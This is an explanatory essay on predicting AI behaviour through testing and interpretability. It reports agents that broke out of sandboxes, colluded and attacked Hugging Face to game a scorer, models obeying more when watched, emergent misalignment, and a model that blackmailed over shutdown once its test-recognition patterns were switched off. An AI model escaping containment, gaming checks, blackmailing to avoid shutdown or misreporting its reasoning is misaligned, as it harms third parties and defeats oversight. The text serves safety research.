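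The case shows that tests can find serious problems, but it doesn't show what share of those problems tests find. OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such searches can find failures that a random sample would miss, but they can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the agents choose the situations.

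### What the agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit flaws in software. It ran them in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages and helped one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and without payment.

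Their August report draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Scores from a test designed for separate agents could not have predicted this, because a score records whether an agent completed its task, while the most important behaviour arose from communication between agents. The investigation shows what happened more clearly than how often to expect it, because nearly all its data came from one week, while OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. OpenAI now holds that companies should train their most advanced models without live internet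 access, which limits what an agent can do even when nobody has predicted what it will try.

### Predicting results without predicting actions

People who know a system's goal can sometimes predict what it will achieve in unfamiliar situations. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that we can expect a more capable agent to get what it wants even if we don't know what it will do. An amateur who could always predict a chess engine's next move could play as well as the engine by making the moves she predicted. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict all its moves, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her.

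Chess ratings put a number on this. If a player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An engine rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 0.99 points per game. The ratings come from the results of past games, and the formula that predicts the score from them uses no information about individual moves, just as the gas law uses none about the paths of individual molecules.

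"The engine will win" is therefore an empirical law stated in terms of a goal. It covers new positions because the engine will look for good moves there too. But it holds only if we have identified the engine's goal correctly. In antichess, a player wins by losing all her pieces. Someone who expects a strong antichess engine to protect its pieces will be wrong about the result, and she will be wrong more reliably if the engine is stronger.

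A mistake about a system's goal can last a long time if two goals have led to the same behaviour in every case so far. Imagine a chess engine that aims only to capture as many pieces as it can in the next few moves. It beats most weak players, because a player who loses most of her pieces usually loses the game. These victories fit the goal of winning and the goal of capturing equally well. But a strong player can offer the engine a queen as bait and then checkmate it.

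To predict what the July agents did, an observer would have needed to know both their goal and what they expected of the scorer. Someone who thought they aimed to complete their tasks honestly would have expected them to stay in their sandboxes. The goal of getting a pass from the scorer explains their behaviour better, but is not enough to predict it. According to Greenblatt, the agents put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate because they wrongly expected the scorer to fail any agent that had plainly cheated.

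A language model may also lack a single goal that holds across situations. Nobody writes a goal into its weights the way programmers write one into a chess engine. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports an experiment in which ten models received rules that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models were told that some answers might be monitored and that others would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the difference in obedience between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. About a quarter of the variation depended on the combination of model and value, although the wording of the rules may account for some of this. A single rule such as "it obeys when watched" would predict the behaviour of some of these models well and others badly.

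### Trust in people and medicines

People trust medicines and one another based on how they have behaved. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971. If doctors had waited to learn how it worked, patients would have gone without a useful drug for 72 years. Anyone who argues that nobody should use an AI system until someone can explain it would need a reason that doesn't also apply to aspirin.

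Statistically, testing an AI system is like testing a drug, because both kinds of test can miss rare events. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including a case. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug. The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in the United States in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. AI systems need the same kind of monitoring after release.

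The comparison with drug trials holds less well when models can recognise tests. A pill acts the same way whether or not it is part of a trial. Patients can respond to knowing that they are being treated, so researchers give some of them a dummy pill and don't tell patients which kind they have. Evaluators do something similar when they try to make a test look like real use, but models are getting better at recognising these tests.

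A medicine such as aspirin also contains the same compound in every packet, whereas a company may replace an AI model within months or train it further. Even training on a narrow task can make a model behave harmfully on other tasks. OpenAI accepts that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

People, unlike pills, recognise tests. A learner driver takes more care with an examiner in the car, but examiners have long experience of how people drive after passing, and drivers who later break the rules can lose their licences. Nobody has comparable experience of a new AI model. A fault in a model can also affect many more decisions than one bad driver makes, because every copy has the fault and the same unusual situation can trigger it in thousands of copies at once.

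The comparison is strongest for an AI system with fixed weights that does a familiar task and makes mistakes people can see and undo. A company that uses such a system to sort customers' letters can check a random sample each week and stop using it if errors rise. The comparison is weakest for an agent that has just received access to bank accounts or other computers. A hospital lets a junior surgeon operate alone after she has done well under supervision, but it relies on her operating much the same way when the supervisor leaves the room.

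## Looking inside a network for the causes of its behaviour

Tests of behaviour can miss a difference between two AI systems, so researchers in interpretability look for it in the computations inside each one.

### Complete records, missing explanation

Developers can inspect every part of a neural network, as Hume could not with his loaf. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of an explanation to complexity, not opacity. Developers can also record the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

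Reading all the weights in a network with 70 billion of them would take about 2,200 years at one per second, and would explain little about the network's behaviour. To explain it, researchers need to know which patterns among the weights matter and what each one does. Similarly, a list of the positions of all the atoms in a loaf would do little to explain why bread nourishes people. Someone who wanted to know that would first have to find the starch among the atoms, and then work out what the body does with it.

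The term "hidden cause" fits such a pattern only loosely, because a researcher may have recorded every number in it without recognising it. She needs a better analysis rather than the better instrument that Boyle needed. People outside the company that built a model often can't see the causes at all, because many companies don't publish their models' weights.

Experiments are also easier to run on networks. A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, change one pattern of activity the second time, and see what difference it makes. This lets her answer counterfactual questions about a single case, which researchers in medicine or economics usually can't do. For example, a woman who slept well after a walk can't live the same day again without the walk to see whether she would have slept as well.

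### How researchers identify a cause

A single number inside a network rarely has a single meaning, because networks represent more concepts than they have numbers to spare. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across many numbers at once. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

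x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Here x is the set of activations at one point in the network, each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and guess what it represents by reading the texts in which it is most active.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million features, and used it to graph which features influence which others on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the replacement model in detail. Because it only approximates the original, the graph is a hypothesis that they had to test on the original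 model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey's team investigated in four steps:

1. They found groups of features that were active on the prompt, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital.
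2. They proposed that the Dallas group activates the Texas group, which combines with the capital group to produce "Austin".
3. They suppressed one group at a time in the original model.
4. They compared the results with the proposal.

Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the capital group, as the proposal implied. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain that answer, although the graph suggests that the model uses a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps.

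Changes in the model's answers are better evidence that the graph is right than changes in other features are. This is because the technique holds some activations fixed during an experiment, so in certain cases the features are bound to respond as the graph predicts.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two calculations in parallel. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which deals only with last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

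The method has no step that corresponds to carrying a 1. It gives the right answer as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5, and here the estimate is off by 3.

To see what each feature does, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for the feature's role, because the researchers had identified it in plain sums and could predict how the last digit would change.

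The model's explanation of how it got 95 was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This did not match the computation it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. A model's explanation can therefore sound sincere and describe correct arithmetic, yet be wrong about how the model produced its answer.

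The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another. They present their examples as proof that particular mechanisms exist, but warn that these successes are a biased sample.

### From bad advice to broad harm

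Interpretability would be more useful if it could explain behaviour that surprised the people who trained a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts. An automatic grader counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious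 intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Copies that learned from wrong answers became misaligned, whichever subject the answers covered, while copies that learned from correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked a copy that had learned only from bad advice about cars for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

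The wrong answers came from a language model that had been instructed to give them, so they might have contained traces of malice that the new model copied. The researchers checked this with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for bad advice. The model again became broadly misaligned. A single number carries far less information than a written answer, so the tendency was probably already present in the model in some form.

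To find it, Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity on the 44 prompts before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original model's activations and checked whether this produced misaligned answers. After adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, they selected the ten features with the strongest effect.

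The most powerful of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

The first of those results is weak evidence on its own, because adding a feature that stands for villains' speech should make a model talk like a villain, whatever caused the original problem. The subtraction is more informative, because it shows that the misaligned copies depended on the feature. The selection is further evidence, since the procedure picked a villain feature out of 2.1 million candidates even though it wasn't designed to look for one.

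Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, while learning to predict text. In their explanation, when training later rewards bad advice about cars, making a bad character more active is an easy way to lower the loss. The same character also influences answers about money and power, so the harm spreads to those topics. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models in the study.

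The mechanism is plausible but incomplete. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors. Each harmful data set also produced a different mixture of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. The researchers say that explaining the differences would probably require tracing how the features interact.

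The effect was easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the misaligned copy gave almost no misaligned answers. A copy given the same amount of training on correct health advice gave misaligned answers 0.5% of the time, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the narrow habit that had led to the misalignment partly survived.

### When a simpler detector works better

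In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting when a user is asking a model for something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that contained a dangerous request but asked only how many words were in it.

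The team compared detectors built from the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted number, adds the results and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. They fitted the detectors to about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the fitting data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the original ones. A detector that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those it had learned from but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept the autoencoders as a tool.

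A linear probe is an empirical law about a network's interior. It relates activations to harmful requests without explaining the relation, and in this test it predicted better than features people could interpret. But the features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect brackets and failed as soon as the formatting changed, so the team corrected the data before running the comparison. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can also uncover misleading patterns of this kind.

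The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test does not address the main claims made for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a network's concepts might not yield a better detector, because nothing guarantees that a rule based on a few concepts will carry over to new cases better than a rule based on all the activations. The DeepMind team answered that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concepts, and that several other attempts to use sparse autoencoders had failed too.

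Marks seems right that a poor detector doesn't prove the features are unreal. There is more direct evidence that autoencoders miss many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may differ from the artificial data. But if the figure is even roughly representative, failing to find a feature for deception, for example, is very weak evidence that the network lacks one. Researchers can still trust a feature that has passed tests of its own, as the toxic persona feature has.

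### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Passing a test would be weaker evidence for an explanation if many incompatible explanations could pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network had two inner layers of three neurons each (a neuron is a unit that computes one activation).

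There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A alone is 1 or B alone is 1. The two methods always give the same output but go through different intermediate steps:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | A alone | B alone | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
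| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only a network's inputs and outputs cannot tell which method it uses. Looking inside should reveal the method, and interpretability researchers have two standard ways to do this.

One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. Méloux's team found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

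The second way is to start with a method of calculation and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on another input, and check whether the output changes as the method implies. The team tried two methods of calculating XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

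Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

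This underdetermination is unusual. Scientists later decided between the two pictures of a gas using experimental evidence that Boyle lacked, but Méloux and colleagues already had every weight and could run every experiment. If their explanations still fit equally well, researchers need stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation, because there are no further parts to discover.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, instead of looking for a single true one. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that appear to describe different basic quantities but always make the same predictions. Another response is to set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's activity and justify whatever it leaves out. In their experiments,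 preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They accept that results from tiny networks may not carry over to large language models, but say that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

The practical response works as long as the rival explanations lead to the same predictions in the cases people care about. Two explanations of the XOR network whose predictions match for all four combinations of inputs are equally good for someone who will never give it anything else. But language models constantly receive inputs that nobody has tried. Two explanations that fit every tested prompt may lead to different predictions for an untested one, and then at most one can be right. Researchers can look for prompts where the predictions differ and run the model on those.

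Some philosophers of mechanistic interpretability are more hopeful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that the fit between a proposed explanation and a model is well defined. They acknowledge that the success of this research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A well-defined measure of fit would let researchers rank explanations, but several could still fit equally well.

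### Words that a model does not write

A method from July 2026 doesn't require researchers to guess what each feature means. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal activity that makes a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later on. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Let h be the activations at one layer and h_final those at the last. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter h_final, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

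J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a new set of activations by J estimates their typical effect on the last layer, and the model's own final step turns this estimate into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words show what the activations generally dispose the model to say. The averaging separates this general disposition from how the model is using a concept in one text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, because a table of slopes such as J is called a Jacobian, and they call the activity it picks out the J-space.

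In one experiment summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The model then answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan, so all four answers seem to draw on a single representation of the country.

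The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

Researchers who read only the J-space can therefore be misled. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in good Spanish, where an observer with only the lens would have predicted French. A harmful habit that a model has practised as thoroughly as Spanish grammar might not show up in the J-space either.

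Gurnee and colleagues describe further limits of the lens. It finds only single-token concepts, although they have ways to extend it, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. They also invited outside comments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work point out that people, too, often invent explanations for what they have done, much as Claude did with addition. Another commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

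### Predicting behaviour in advance

Knowledge of internal causes should be most useful for cases that nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained models on mixtures of harmful and correct examples. With health advice, misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the examples were harmful, and with code only once three quarters were. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% were harmful and the models still scored 0% on the test of misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on other tests.

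An engineer who monitored the feature could therefore have had a warning before the standard test showed anything wrong. It is less clear whether that warning counts as a prediction. The models with 5% bad data may have been harmless, in which case the feature gave a false alarm about them while correctly indicating what more bad data would do. The researchers also chose the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But someone would have had to pick them out of that list without knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

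Anthropic reports that, in one case, changing a model's internals exposed behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. In a made-up scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Some earlier models had threatened to blackmail him, but the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" inside the model before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

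The experiment shows that the good behaviour depended on those patterns. If switching them off does nothing else, it would also show how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real. But it is hard to guarantee that there are no other effects, since the pattern for "fictional" presumably has other uses, and switching it off may leave the model in a state that no real situation would produce.

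Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their theory. If a model reasons with the same patterns that it uses for things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted tasks, on which they had not trained it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing the patterns for these words largely undid the improvement. This is a success for the theory, because the prediction was specific and could have failed. However, the prediction was about the effect of a new kind of training, not about how an existing model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

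Narrow, harmful training makes a model's answers much worse on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity that test questions produced inside models before this training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also saw signs that a model's scores before and after training are correlated, so finding out what the internal measurements add requires comparing them with a forecast based on the earlier scores alone.

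These results show that internal evidence can give a warning that a particular behavioural test does not. They do not settle whether it gives better forecasts than the same effort spent on more and better tests. Two teams could test this by forecasting the behaviour of unfamiliar models, one from tests alone and the other from tests and internal measurements together. Both would need equal time and computing power, and both would have to count their false alarms. Marks describes a related exercise in which researchers searched for a flaw that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a strong alternative to sparse autoencoders, which had looked especially useful for this.
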